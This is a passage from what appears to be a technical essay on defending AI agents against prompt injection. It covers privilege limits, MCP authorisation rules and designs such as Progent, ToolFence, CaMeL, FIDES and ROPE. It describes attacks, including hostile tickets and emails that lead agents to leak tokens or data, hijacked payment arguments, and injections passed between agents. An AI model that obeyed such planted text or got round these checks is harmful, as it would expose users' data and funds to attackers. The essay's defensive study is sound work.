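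These rates probably overstate the problem in everyday use, where the first call to a tool usually works. But an outsider may be able to cause errors, for instance by sending a malformed file, which might push an agent towards a broader tool, though Yang and colleagues did not test this.

General safety training didn't reliably lower the over-privileged rate. The researchers applied AgentAlign, a method that teaches agents to refuse harmful requests, to two small models. Ministral-8B's score for harmful behaviour fell from 67.4% to 10.5%, but its over-privileged rate fell only from 68.8% to 62.5%. For Qwen2.5-7B, the harmful score fell from 41.9% to 6.7%, while the over-privileged rate rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. This makes sense because a request to enrol a student is legitimate, so the agent has no reason to refuse it.

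They also added a security principle to the standing instructions, telling the agent to prefer the least privileged tool, avoid elevated permissions unless necessary, and retry at the same level before moving up. This reduced over-privileged choices, but the effect weakened after tools failed.

Training aimed at the problem worked better. The researchers first showed models examples of careful tool choice, then used reinforcement learning that rewarded finishing with narrow tools and penalised escalating too early. Qwen3-8B's rate fell from 64.9% to 27.02%. Qwen3-4B ended at 39.71%, and a version that reasons before answering ended at 18.93%. Scores on general tests of knowledge, mathematics and tool use changed little.

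The training and test scenarios were separate, but both had one error followed by success, so the models may partly have learned that a second try works. Even the best of the trained models chose too much privilege in almost one scenario in five. If the accounts assistant has no tool for changing bank details while it is reading a supplier's email, it can't choose that tool after an error, whatever its training.

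## Narrowing a plug-in's credentials, operations and parameters

A company can restrict a plug-in's credential, its operations and the parameters of each call. The plug-in presents its credential to a system such as a mail server or ledger, and the credential limits what anyone holding it can do there. The operations are the actions the plug-in offers the model. The parameters are the details of one call, such as the recipient of an email or the account that receives a payment.

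Limits on a credential still apply if someone steals it, because the mail server or the ledger enforces them. Limits on operations and parameters can be much finer, but the plug-in or the host enforces them, so a thief can bypass them by using a stolen credential to connect directly to the ledger. An agent can also bypass them if it can run commands and find the credential on its own machine.

### Scopes and identities

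Many online services issue credentials through OAuth, a standard that lets a user give an application access to an account without sharing the password. The user logs in at an authorisation server and approves a list of permissions called scopes. The server then issues an access token, a string of characters that the application attaches to each request. The token is usually a bearer token, which works for anyone who has it.

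A scope usually names a kind of action, such as reading files or sending mail, and rarely a particular record. Scopes can keep the accounts assistant out of the payroll or make its access to a mailbox read-only, but they generally can't express "pay only this supplier". Many services don't make their scopes even this narrow. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* lists wildcard scopes among the common mistakes, along with bundling unrelated privileges to avoid asking the user again. It also warns servers not to rely on a token's scopes without doing their own authorisation checks.

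The company also has to choose whose authority the plug-in uses. With a shared service account, the plug-in uses the same login for every clerk, so that account needs enough rights for all their work. A junior clerk might then get restricted records just by asking the assistant for them, and the ledger's log would show only the assistant's name. If the plug-in acts as the user instead, the ledger applies that clerk's own limits and logs the clerk's name.

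Acting as the user can still give a plug-in too much access. In the ServiceNow demonstration, the agents had an administrator's rights because an administrator had started the conversation. The company could give the accounts assistant a token in the clerk's name with fewer scopes than the clerk has, so that the ledger allows only what both the clerk and the assistant may do. A job that sorts invoices overnight has no user to act for, so it should get its own service account that can only read invoices.

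### One service, a short life and a way to cancel

A token should work at only one service, the service OAuth calls its audience. Otherwise, a dishonest mail plug-in that received the clerk's token could also use it to read the ledger. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) requires the client to name the server a token is for and the server to reject tokens issued for any other server. A server that calls another service must get a separate token. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) forbids it from passing on the one it received.

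Short lifetimes limit the damage a stolen access token can do. A token that expires after ten minutes is useless to someone who finds it in last week's log. So that the clerk doesn't have to log in every ten minutes, the authorisation server may also issue a refresh token, which the application exchanges for new access tokens. This makes the refresh token more useful to a thief. Some servers replace it at each use, so that a thief and the real application can't both keep using it unnoticed.

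A short token lifetime gives almost no protection against a hostile email, because the attacker acts through the assistant, which renews its token as usual.

Revoking a token cancels it before it expires. This is much easier if each plug-in has its own narrow token, since revoking a shared token stops every plug-in that uses it. Some services check a token's signature and expiry time without contacting the authorisation server, so they may accept a revoked token until it expires.

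### MCP's authorisation rules of July 2026

Some of MCP's token rules predate the July 2026 revision. The June 2025 version already required clients to name the target server (Model Context Protocol, 2025), and the November 2025 version added a way to request further scopes step by step (Model Context Protocol, 2025).

The July changes mostly help a client tell authorisation servers apart. An assistant with a dozen plug-ins may deal with a dozen of these, and an attacker who runs one can try to make the client send it a login code that another server issued. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), the client must now compare any issuer named in the response with the server it expected. It must also keep the credentials that identify it to each server separate. The Agentic AI Foundation, which oversees the protocol, says the changes make it less likely that one party will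 accept an authorisation that came from somewhere else.

The revision also deprecates Dynamic Client Registration, in which an application automatically registers with an authorisation server. The replacement identifies an application by the web address of a document that describes it.

These measures protect the login, but they don't limit what an assistant does with a valid token. The specification leaves much of that control to whoever builds the client and the servers.

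| Duty in the July 2026 specification | Strength | Who has to do it |
|---|---|---|
| Use authorisation at all | Optional | Whoever builds the MCP server |
| Accept only tokens issued for this server | Required | MCP server |
| Check the issuer's name when the response includes one | Required, new in July | Client |
| Include the issuer's name in the response | Recommended, new in July | Authorisation server |
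| Request only the scopes an operation needs | Recommended | Client, guided by the MCP server |
| Issue short-lived access tokens | Recommended | Authorisation server |
| Replace refresh tokens at each use, for clients that can't keep a secret | Required | Authorisation server |

The required duties apply only to servers that use authorisation. They do not cover plug-ins that run on the user's computer and exchange messages directly with the host. These plug-ins take their credentials from the environment, which often means a long-lived key in a settings file.

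One weak spot in the guidance on scopes is that the client should request every scope the server lists if the server doesn't specify which ones an operation needs. Model Context Protocol justifies this on the grounds that a general-purpose client can't determine which scopes are appropriate, whereas the user and the authorisation server can decide at the consent screen. But the same document describes an attacker who gains broad access from a stolen token because the server listed every scope and the client requested them all. The first token will be narrow only if the server's developer kept the list short.

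Another weakness is that scopes accumulate. When a token lacks a scope, the server rejects the call and identifies the missing scope, and the client should then request a new token with that scope added to the old ones. If the accounts assistant schedules a payment at noon, it may still have the payment scope when it opens the mail at three, although it should lose privileges when a stranger's text arrives. The specification allows clients to handle the rejection in other ways, so the company could have its host use a separate token for payments and discard it afterwards.

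July's revision also removed sessions from the protocol. A server that needs to keep data between calls now issues a handle, such as the ID of a shopping cart, which the client sends back as an ordinary argument. Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, argues that this moves enforcement from the protocol to endpoints and developers, because hostile text can be used to plant or read a handle. The title overstates the risk for servers that follow the rules, which forbid treating possession of a handle as authentication. However, the rules only recommend tying each handle to the user who received it, and this doesn't help if hostile text gets the assistant to use the wrong one of the clerk's own handles.

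In May 2026, the NSA criticized many MCP implementations for having no authentication, and said that those with it often don't distinguish reading a record from changing or deleting it. It also found that MCP gives the two sides no way to exchange role permissions when they connect. The July changes to MCP don't add one.

### "Reply to message 123"

The list of operations determines how much of the credential's power the model can use. A plug-in that offers "use the mailbox" might let the model read every folder, forward messages, delete them or create a rule that copies all future mail to an outside address. The accounts assistant only needs to answer suppliers. A "reply to message 123" operation takes only a message number and the reply text. The plug-in's code finds the recipient, so the model cannot supply a different address.

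The code still has to choose the recipient carefully, because an email can specify a reply address that differs from the sender's, and the sender may be a stranger. The plug-in should check that the sender is a supplier in the ledger and send the reply to the address on record.

A database plug-in that runs any SQL the model writes exposes every table its credential can reach. A developer can instead write a fixed query in advance, such as "find invoice by number", so that the model supplies only the number, as in the parameterised queries used to prevent SQL injection. Letting the model write any read-only SQL is a poor substitute, because an attacker could still use it to read sensitive data such as bank details.

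Someone has to write each of these operations, and clerks will ask for reports that nobody anticipated. The company could give its analysts a separate assistant that can run any SQL query on a copy of the database with the bank details removed, and that isn't connected to a mailbox.

The plug-in's code must refuse any operation that isn't on its list of permitted operations. Leaving an operation out of the description the model receives isn't enough, because hostile text can name the operation and the model can then write a call to it. A rule in the standing instructions is also weak, because the model may not follow it. Ordinary code checks every request against the list in the same way, whatever text the model has read.

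### An allowed tool with an attacker's argument

If the accounts assistant is allowed to make payments, an attacker can divert one by changing the account number in a permitted call, without needing a forbidden tool. Li, Cao and Xiao (2026) call this within-tool hijacking in *ToolFence*.

In 524 of AgentDojo's 629 pairs of user and attacker tasks, the attack needs a tool that the user's task doesn't. In another 85, the attack is "within-tool", meaning it uses only tools the user's task needs, but with different arguments. The remaining 20 fit neither group. Among the banking tasks, 42 of 144 attacks are within-tool, so even a perfect list of permitted tools would fail to block nearly three in ten.

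A parameter is safest when the model doesn't supply it, so the payment operation should take only an order number and get the amount and account from the ledger. When the model must supply a value, code can compare it with a list or a limit, or check where it came from.

The table applies all of this to the accounts assistant.

| Plug-in and layer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Email, credential | Shared login to every company mailbox, valid until someone changes the password | The clerk's token for the supplier mailbox only, valid for ten minutes |
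| Email, operations | Read, send, forward, delete, create rules | Read a message, save a draft, reply to a message |
| Email, parameters | Any recipient and any attachment | Recipient from the supplier's record, no copies to others, no attachments |
| Ledger, credential | Database login that can read and write every table | The clerk's token for orders, invoices and payments, without the right to change bank details |
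| Ledger, operations | Run any SQL | Find an invoice, propose a change of bank details, schedule a payment |
| Ledger, parameters | Any value the model writes | An existing order number, with the amount and account from the ledger, one payment per order and a limit of $5,000 |

The assistant can still do the clerks' routine work, but a person now has to accept each change of bank details. An attacker might still get it to pay a real invoice early or write a misleading message to a supplier. These limits stay the same whatever the assistant has read, so the company should also keep removing the payment operation once a supplier's text is in the model's input.

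### Progent

Fixed limits have to be broad enough for every task the assistant does. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that applies narrower limits for each request. It sits between the agent and its tools and checks every call against a list of rules, called a policy. Each rule allows or forbids a tool and can set conditions on the call's arguments. The program applies the forbidding rules first and blocks any call that no rule allows.

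A language model writes the first policy from the user's request, before the agent has read anything else. In one example, a user asks the agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice, and the first policy allows only a search for that email. In it, Alice asks for a summary of recent mail to be posted to the user's Slack, so the model proposes a wider policy that also allows reading mail and posting to Slack. When the agent finds the user's Slack name, the model narrows the posting rule to that recipient. The agent then reads another email, which contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. The program blocks the call because no rule allows sending email, and the agent finishes the summary.

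Alice's legitimate request and the stranger's hostile one both arrived in emails, so the model that updates the policy could be fooled too. Progent therefore passes each proposed policy to an SMT solver, a program that can determine whether a logical formula always holds. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, the new policy P′ takes effect automatically only when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

Any policy that would allow a new call needs approval. In the AgentDojo tests, only 6% of updates did.

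With GPT-4o as the model, attacks on AgentDojo succeeded 39.9% of the time without Progent and 1.0% of the time with it. On Agent Security Bench (ASB), another set of attack tests, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Shi and colleagues report that the agent completed about as many user tasks with Progent as without it. The first policy, without updates, reduced attack success on AgentDojo to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, the rate was 0%.

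The 1.0% mostly reflects the policy-writing model's judgement rather than the solver's guarantee, because the researchers had the system approve every expansion in that test to simulate a careless user. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that hostile tool results might cause Progent's updates to relax its rules, and an approver who accepts everything would let that happen. Denying every expansion avoids this but would have left the Slack summary unfinished.

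Many of the remaining failures on ASB involved attack tools with names and descriptions very similar to those of legitimate ones. Handwritten rules stopped all of these attacks. Writing rules by hand is realistic for the accounts assistant, which has few operations, but would be tedious for a general office assistant. Progent also doesn't address attacks that stay within the permitted calls, such as a web page that leads an agent to prefer one seller's product, or attacks that only change what the agent tells the user.

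### ToolFence

ToolFence also writes limits for each request, but concentrates on where the arguments come from. It works as follows:

1. Before the agent reads any outside material, a separate model turns the user's request into a list of capabilities. It sees only the request and tool definitions that the system's owner has reviewed, so a plug-in's description of itself can't add a privilege.
2. Each capability names a tool, the kind of effect it has and how many times the agent may use it. It also gives a source for each sensitive argument. The value must match the user's request or a trusted record, or it must come from a particular field in the output of a particular tool. The agent can choose only the arguments that carry no authority.
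3. When the agent proposes a call, ordinary code checks that a capability covers it, that the arguments match their sources, that the task has reached the right stage and that the capability has uses left. The code reserves a use before the call goes out, so the same payment can't happen twice.
4. If no capability covers the call, the code blocks it and can refer it to another model, which judges whether the user's request needs it. If the model approves, the code adds a capability and the agent has to propose the call again.
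5. Tool results go back to the agent as data. They can supply a value that a capability calls for, but they can't create a capability.

Suppose the user asks the agent to pay $100 to BillPay. ToolFence creates a capability for one payment of that amount to that recipient. If hostile text in a tool result gets the agent to propose paying $100 to Mallory instead, the tool and amount match but the recipient doesn't, so the payment fails.

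Li and colleagues tested ToolFence with four models. The table gives the results for Qwen3-max, without ToolFence and then with it.

| Test | Attack success | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, instructions in tool results | 21.2% → 0.0% | 66.3% → 64.3% | 55.2% → 62.1% |
| ASB, instructions in tool results and memory | 40.2% → 4.2% | 71.5% → 67.2% | 46.3% → 48.4% |
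| MCPTox, instructions in tool descriptions | 38.1% → 6.1% | 67.2% → 65.4% | 43.4% → 56.2% |
| AgentLAB, attacks spread over many steps | 76.3% → 29.4% | 62.4% → 61.1% | 35.1% → 50.3% |

No AgentDojo attack succeeded with the other three models either. On a sample of AgentDojo tasks, ToolFence took 1.63 times as long as the unprotected agent.

The researchers also removed parts of the system one at a time, using Llama3.3-70B on ASB. Without the argument checks, attack success rose from 5.1% to 24.0%, so the checks stop many attacks that a list of tools would miss. Removing them barely changed task completion under attack, which went from 44.3% to 45.0%. Without the model that adds missing capabilities, task completion fell to 35.8%, below the unprotected agent's 40.1%, so the first list of capabilities is evidently often too short.

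In another test, the full set of checks let through five of 285 unauthorised calls. All five came from one task in which the user's request gave the attacker's account as that of a new landlord. The code accepted the account because it came from an approved source. A false invoice would cause the same problem if a capability required the account number to come from the invoice, because the attacker's number would pass the check. The capability should require the number in the ledger instead.

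AgentLAB shows a different weakness. Its attacks spread hostile text over several records, such as search results and emails, so that the harmful step looks like a necessary part of the task. The reviewing model may then approve a capability that is too broad. The AgentLAB attacks had been refined in advance against a different model, and the AgentDojo attacks were six fixed templates. An attacker who knew how ToolFence works would probably target the reviewing model and might succeed more often.

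ToolFence's 0% on AgentDojo doesn't show that it is better than Progent, because the two evaluations used different models and attacks. Their unprotected agents also failed at different rates, 21.2% and 39.9%.

### GitHub, Supabase and Salesloft Drift

An issue filed by an outsider could lead the GitHub MCP server to expose private code because the server's credential was too broad. The NSA describes users giving the server blanket permission to read and write on their behalf across public and private repositories. Malicious or compromised tools could then copy private content into a public repository without the user's knowledge. Allowing fewer operations wouldn't have helped much, because a programmer's assistant needs to read repositories and write to them. A credential limited to the repository the user was working on would have prevented access to the private ones.

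Supabase, which hosts databases for software developers, has row-level security rules that determine which rows each user can see, but one database role bypasses them. In a 2025 demonstration, the security company General Analysis gave a coding assistant that role through Supabase's MCP server. An outsider's support ticket contained instructions for the assistant. When a developer asked the assistant to look at the tickets, it read a private table of tokens and wrote the contents into the ticket, where the outsider could see them.

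A role bound by the row-level rules and limited to support tickets would have protected the tokens. A read-only connection would have stopped the assistant from writing them into the ticket, though it could still have read them. A fixed query for open tickets would have prevented both the read and the write, since the model could not have queried another table.

In August 2025, attackers stole the OAuth tokens that connected Salesloft's Drift, a chat product for sales teams, to the customer records many companies kept in Salesforce. They used the tokens to copy data from hundreds of companies' Salesforce accounts. The attackers did not need prompt injection, because the tokens were genuine and Salesforce accepted their requests.

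Limits on Drift's operations or parameters would have made no difference, because the attackers used the tokens without going through Drift. Narrower scopes would have reduced the data the attackers could copy with each token, and a rule that accepted the tokens only from Drift's network addresses could have blocked their use elsewhere. Short-lived access tokens would have helped only if the attackers had no refresh tokens to renew them. A customer that knew the connection still existed could also have cut off the access by revoking its token.

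## Separating the part that reads from the part that acts

If the accounts assistant loses the power to pay as soon as it opens an invoice, a clerk has to make the payment. Developers can recover some of the lost automation by splitting the assistant in two, so that the part that can pay never reads the invoice.

Privilege separation means dividing a program so that the part exposed to untrusted input has few privileges and another part holds the rest. The idea comes from operating systems. A remote login server processes messages from anyone on the internet, but it also needs high privileges to check passwords and log users in. If one program does both, a bug in the code that handles messages can give an attacker all its privileges. OpenSSH, a widely used login server, therefore runs as two processes. One handles network traffic with almost no privileges. The other is much smaller and can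 check passwords, but it accepts only a short list of requests in a fixed format. An attacker who takes over the network process can do little more than make those requests.

### A planner and a reader

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed a similar division for language models. A planner receives the user's request, decides what to do and can call tools, but never receives untrusted text. A reader processes that text and answers questions about it, but has no tools.

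The reader's answer could repeat an injected instruction, so the planner must not receive the answer either. Ordinary program code stores the answer under a name, such as VAR1, and gives the planner only the name. In an example from *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025), a planner has a reader find an email address in a document. The planner then writes a call that sends a message to VAR1, and the code replaces VAR1 with the real address when it makes the call.

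Error messages could also bring hostile text back to the planner. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) describes a two-model agent that operates a computer through its screen. The planner sees only the trusted parts of the screen. When the software blocks one of the planner's calls, it gives the planner a fixed reason that quotes no content.

The split stops a hostile email from choosing which tools run, but the email can still affect the values those tools receive. In an example from *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), the reader drafts a reply to an email and has access to private notes. Text in the email causes the reader to copy the notes into the reply, which the planner then sends as planned without seeing its contents.

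### Six design patterns

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues compare six ways to build an agent so that untrusted input can't trigger a harmful action. They think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while they depend on current language models, so each of their patterns limits the tasks an agent can do to make it more secure.

| Pattern | How it works | What untrusted text can still influence | What it rules out |
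|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing, if the text is only in the results | Requests nobody anticipated, and tasks that involve reading a result |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes a list of tool calls before it reads anything from outside | The contents of those calls, such as the body of an email | Tasks whose next call depends on an earlier result |
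| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and returns a restricted answer, and code or another model combines the answers | The answer about that one document | Tasks that require reading several documents together |
| Dual model | The planner handles the reader's answers by name only | The contents of those answers | Tasks in which the planner has to know what the text says |
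| Code then execute | The planner writes a program that can call tools and readers | The values in the program, and which of its branches runs | Steps the program doesn't contain |
| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's request from the model's input before the model writes its answer | The search or action that the request led to | Answers that depend on details of the request |

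Context minimisation guards against a hostile user, such as a customer who tries to talk a car dealer's chatbot into a large discount. The other patterns mainly protect the user from other people's text.

A fixed plan can still be dangerous if its tools are broad. Suppose an agent commits to using only two commands, one that finds files and one that moves them. Hostile text in a file could get the agent to find sensitive documents and move them to a public network drive.

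Map-reduce gives better protection when the system needs only a narrow answer about each document. In one example, an agent collects this month's invoices from a folder and emails them to the accounting department. A separate model reads each file and outputs only whether it is an invoice. A hostile file can at most get itself included, which its sender could also achieve by submitting a real invoice. The same design for screening CVs lets applicants inflate their own scores but not lower anyone else's.

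The restrictions are a bigger drawback for a coding agent. In the safest design Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider, a reader turns outside documentation into a strict list of functions, whose names might be limited to 30 characters, for example. This leaves little room for an injected instruction, but the agent loses the explanations and worked examples that programmers rely on.

### CaMeL: a plan written as code

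CaMeL, from the 2025 Google DeepMind paper *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, is the best-known code-then-execute system. Willison (2025) wrote in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that he had seen "alarmingly little progress" on prompt injection in two and a half years, and that this paper was finally an exception.

Suppose a clerk asks the accounts assistant to email a summary of today's payments to Dana in finance. The planner sees only this request and the descriptions of the tools. It writes a short program in a restricted version of the Python language, along these lines:

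```
payments = find_payments(today)
summary  = reader("Summarise these payments", payments)
send_email(to="dana@company.example", body=summary)
```

A separate interpreter runs these lines one at a time. Some payment references contain suppliers' wording, so the second line passes them to a reader without tools. The interpreter stores the reader's output as "summary", and the planner never receives it. A hostile payment reference can distort the summary, but it can't add a fourth line or change Dana's address. If the program contains an "if" statement, untrusted text may affect which branch runs, but both branches were in the program before the reader processed the text.

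The interpreter also labels every value. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) explains that these labels record where the value came from and who may read it. The paper calls them capabilities, although they mainly describe data rather than grant access as capabilities do in Hardy's operating system. The interpreter tracks which values each new value depends on, so the summary's labels reflect both the ledger and the suppliers who wrote the references.

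Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that checks the tool, the arguments and their labels. A policy for sending email might require that every recipient be allowed to read the contents. This would stop the summary from going to a stranger, even if hostile text had caused the reader to supply the stranger's address. According to TechSpot, the interpreter can block a sensitive action or ask the user to confirm it.

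### What CaMeL costs

According to *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026), CaMeL was much more secure on the AgentDojo benchmark than several simpler defences, with a comparatively modest loss of usefulness. Teams with competing defences have reported much worse results for CaMeL.

*AgentSys* (2026) found that CaMeL severely reduced usefulness on the same benchmark. CaMeL used 6.09 million tokens, compared with 2.60 million for Progent, and scored 29.97 to Progent's 58.87 on a measure that combines security and completed tasks. *ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL on AgentDyn, a newer benchmark with 60 tasks that require the agent to revise its plan as it works. CaMeL completed none of them with any of four models, while an agent running GPT-4o-mini, a small model, completed 46.7% without a defence.

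CaMeL is poorly suited to AgentDyn because it writes its whole plan at the start. That probably isn't the only reason for its score of zero, because it also failed the 22 of 60 tasks in which the user's request named the action and every parameter. CaMeL needs a planner that writes correct code without seeing the data, and the models in this test were mostly small or old. Peters-Gill and colleagues expect the loss to shrink as models get better at planning and programming.

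A better planner doesn't help when the plan is in the untrusted text. If a clerk tells the assistant to follow the instructions in a supplier's email, the planner can't write a program until someone reads the email. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* concludes that the two-model design has no solution for such tasks.

These tasks may be rarer than they seem. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) distinguishes text that fills in a detail of what the user authorised from text that would expand it. If a user asks an agent to find the quarterly report and send it to Alice, the agent learns the file's name only by searching. CaMeL can handle this because the name can pass through the program as a value. If the search results also contain an instruction to send a copy to someone else, following it would need a new step, which the program can't add. The paper's defence lets the agent read everything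 and reviews its calls afterwards. Attacks succeeded at most 0.63% of the time in its four main tests, but the review depends partly on judgements about meaning that hostile text might influence.

### Who writes the policies

The fixed program protects the order of the steps, and the policies protect the data that moves between them. Someone has to write those policies for each set of tools. *AutoDojo* (2026), which tests defences against attacks that adapt to them, used policies that CaMeL's developers had written separately for each group of AgentDojo tasks. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL with no policies, partly because choosing among the many possible policies would have been arbitrary.

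Writing the rules for the accounts assistant is manageable. Its five operations need perhaps a dozen rules, and the finance department already has views on who may see what. A company that connects a general assistant to forty services would have to write rules for several hundred operations, and a missing rule might go unnoticed until data leaked.

Even a complete set of policies can miss a leak through the program's own decisions. Suppose the program emails a supplier "yes" if the private notes mention a merger and "no" if they don't. Neither word came from the notes, so neither carries their label, but the supplier can now tell whether the notes mention a merger. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* finds that labels that follow data but not such decisions are insufficient for some plans. A refusal can also leak, because an attacker who sees the blocked request's arguments may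 learn something private from them. Seeing only the name of the blocked tool is harmless.

### When one protected agent instructs another

Labels also have to carry over when one agent passes work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three agents, each with its own CaMeL protection. A coordinator took the user's request, a database agent looked up records, and a notification agent could send emails and Slack messages. The user asked for a summary of the job applicants to be sent to Julie on Slack. One database entry contained an instruction to email the data to an outside address.

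The database agent and the coordinator followed their programs correctly. The coordinator put the summary into a message asking the notification agent to send it to Julie. The notification agent treated the whole message, including the summary, as its user's request. Its planner therefore read the injected instruction and wrote a program with an extra line that emailed the applicants' details to the outsider.

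The researchers' fix, multi-CaMeL, sends the trusted instruction and the untrusted data through separate channels and keeps the labels attached. In their tests, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with each agent protected separately and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. Separate protection stopped nearly all attacks in this benchmark, but the applicants' case shows that it can't guarantee protection. Multi-CaMeL completed fewer tasks, though the loss was modest with the strongest models.

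### FIDES: labels without a fixed program

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a Microsoft design that does not require a complete program in advance. FIDES adapts information-flow control, a method security researchers have studied since the 1970s, which labels each piece of data and restricts where it may go, however the software processes it along the way.

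A label has two parts. Confidentiality records who may read the data, and integrity records who could have written it. When the software combines two pieces of data, x and y, the result gets these labels:

readers(xy) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

writers(xy) = writers(x) ∪ writers(y)

Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla may read one document, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another. Then only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both. If the same people could also write to each document, any of the four could have influenced the summary.

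Ordinary code then checks two policies before a tool call. An action with consequences can go ahead only if it is based on trusted data, and information can be sent only if every recipient is allowed to read it. An owner can also apply the first policy separately to each argument of the call. For example, the decision to send a message and the choice of recipient might have to come from trusted data, while the message itself may contain text from the web.

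Under these rules alone, an agent would lose most of its powers after opening one email, like the accounts assistant in a session that never becomes clean. FIDES avoids this by hiding untrusted values from the planner. When the agent reads an email, the planner might receive the date and the verified sender, with variable names in place of the subject and body. FIDES hides only the parts of a result that would make the planner's input less trusted, whereas a dual-model system would hide every result.

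The planner can have a reader answer a question about a hidden value and restrict the answer to a certain type. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit of information, so it can hardly contain an instruction. The planner can use these answers to handle some tasks that a fixed list of calls can't. For example, if a user asks the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and book the meeting, the planner has the reader answer yes or no. If the answer is yes, the reader extracts the date and names into a hidden value, and the planner books the meeting without seeing them. A hostile email can still make the answer yes and put a false meeting in the calendar.

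Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The table shows the share of tasks each agent completed when not under attack. "Checks" means the label policies.

| Tasks | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, with checks | FIDES, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

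Attacks succeeded 152 times against the ordinary agent without checks and 21 times against FIDES with the checks off. With the checks on, none succeeded against FIDES, after the researchers ruled out three that AgentDojo had scored as successes. The checks were therefore decisive in stopping attacks, and hiding the text mainly helped the agent stay useful while the checks were on.

The paper reports that FIDES completes 8 percentage points more tasks than a basic agent with the same checks. But average completion across the four groups of tasks was about 84% for the unprotected agent and 50% for FIDES. With o1, a model that reasons before it answers, FIDES's lead over the basic agent with checks grew to 16 points. Both models tested are now old, so the drop from the unprotected agent would probably be smaller with a current one.

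Banking tasks are a particular problem because many of them tell the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. The researchers found that the right actions depend on what the agent reads in 43.8% of the banking tasks, compared with 5% of the office tasks. This fits the view of Beurer-Kellner and colleagues that an email assistant rarely needs untrusted text to decide what to do next. The figures also suggest that an assistant that pays bills will lose more from these designs than one that manages a calendar.

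In one way, the test was easier for FIDES than real use would be. The researchers labelled a field as untrusted if at least one of AgentDojo's attacks used it, so the labels matched the attacks exactly. A company has to label its data before it knows which fields an attacker will choose.

### ROPE: approved sources for each parameter

CaMeL and FIDES keep hostile text away from the planner. ROPE, by Ma and colleagues, lets the agent's model read everything and keep its tools, but separates out the decision about which values the model may use. Like ROPE, ToolFence ties arguments to approved sources, but ROPE relies more on evidence of origin supplied by the platform, such as an email's verified sender.

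Before the agent is in use, its developers list every tool that can change or send something, along with the parameters that could cause harm, such as the recipient of a payment. Each of these parameters gets a default rule about where its value may come from. Three sources can count as trusted:

- the user's request and the user's own identity
- text from an authenticated source that the user named in the request
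- the user's own records, such as a log of completed payments

A separate model called the router reads each request and adjusts the rules before the agent reads anything. For example, a user might write that Lily has emailed a link to a document, and ask the agent to summarise the document and send her the summary. The router names Lily as a source, so her verified email can supply the link and her address, though neither appears in the request. If the platform authenticates senders properly, an attacker who writes an email claiming to be from Lily can't send it from her address.

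As the agent works, ordinary code sorts the content the agent reads by the labels the platform attached to it, without looking at the wording. Before each sensitive call, the code checks that every restricted value appears in a source accepted by the rule for that value. The whole value must match, so a mention of notevil.com in a trusted text doesn't permit evil.com. Read-only calls always go ahead.

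Ma and colleagues prove that a value found only in text an attacker could write can't reach a parameter with such a source rule, as long as the stamps are truthful, the list of parameters is complete and the records stay free of attackers' values. The last condition can fail if the agent can edit those records. If the accounts assistant copied a thief's account number into the ledger in March, the number would appear to come from a trusted record in April. The check on writing to a record therefore has to be at least as strict as any later check that relies on that record.

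On AgentDyn with GPT-4o-mini, attacks succeeded 49.6% of the time without a defence and 0.3% with ROPE. The agent completed 46.7% of tasks without a defence, 36.7% with ROPE and only 6.7% with Progent, which had reduced usefulness only slightly in its developers' own tests on AgentDojo. Attacks reworded to get past ROPE had almost no effect, because its check doesn't depend on wording.

These results used Claude Opus 4.8 as the router, a much stronger model than the agent it protected. With Gemini 3 Flash as the router, the attack success rate rose to 5.8% because the router relaxed too many rules. A company can forbid the router to relax any default. This reduced the attack success rate to zero with all four routers tested, but with the three cheaper ones the agent completed at most 18.3% of tasks.

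Across both benchmarks and all the models, 51 attacks still succeeded in ways that a check on sources can't cover. In 23, the agent's answer to the user included a hotel that the attacker was promoting, which involved no tool call. In 21, harmful content went to a legitimate recipient, such as a phishing link in a message to a colleague the user had named. In the other seven, the user had let a sensitive value depend entirely on text that an attacker could write.

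ROPE also blocks legitimate payments. In one test, a user asked the agent to collect an electricity bill from a website and pay it, following the instructions on the bill. The account number appeared only on the bill, so ROPE refused to make the payment, although no attack was taking place. Refusing is right if the bill might be false, but it leaves the bill unpaid. In 83 of the 96 failed tasks in which ROPE had blocked a call, the legitimate value appeared only in text that an attacker could have written.

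### One hostile invoice

The accounts assistant has an advantage over that agent because the ledger already holds the account numbers of known suppliers. Suppose the company rebuilds the assistant with a planner and a reader, and a hostile invoice then arrives in the upload folder under a real supplier's name. The company agreed to pay $4,200 for the order, but the invoice is for $4,900. It lists a thief's account number and contains a hidden instruction to change the supplier's bank details.

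A clerk asks the assistant to pay the invoice. The planner hasn't seen it, and writes this program:

```
text    = read_upload("invoice.pdf")
fields  = reader(text, supplier_number, invoice_number, amount)
account = ledger_account(fields.supplier_number)
schedule_payment(account, fields.amount, fields.invoice_number)
```

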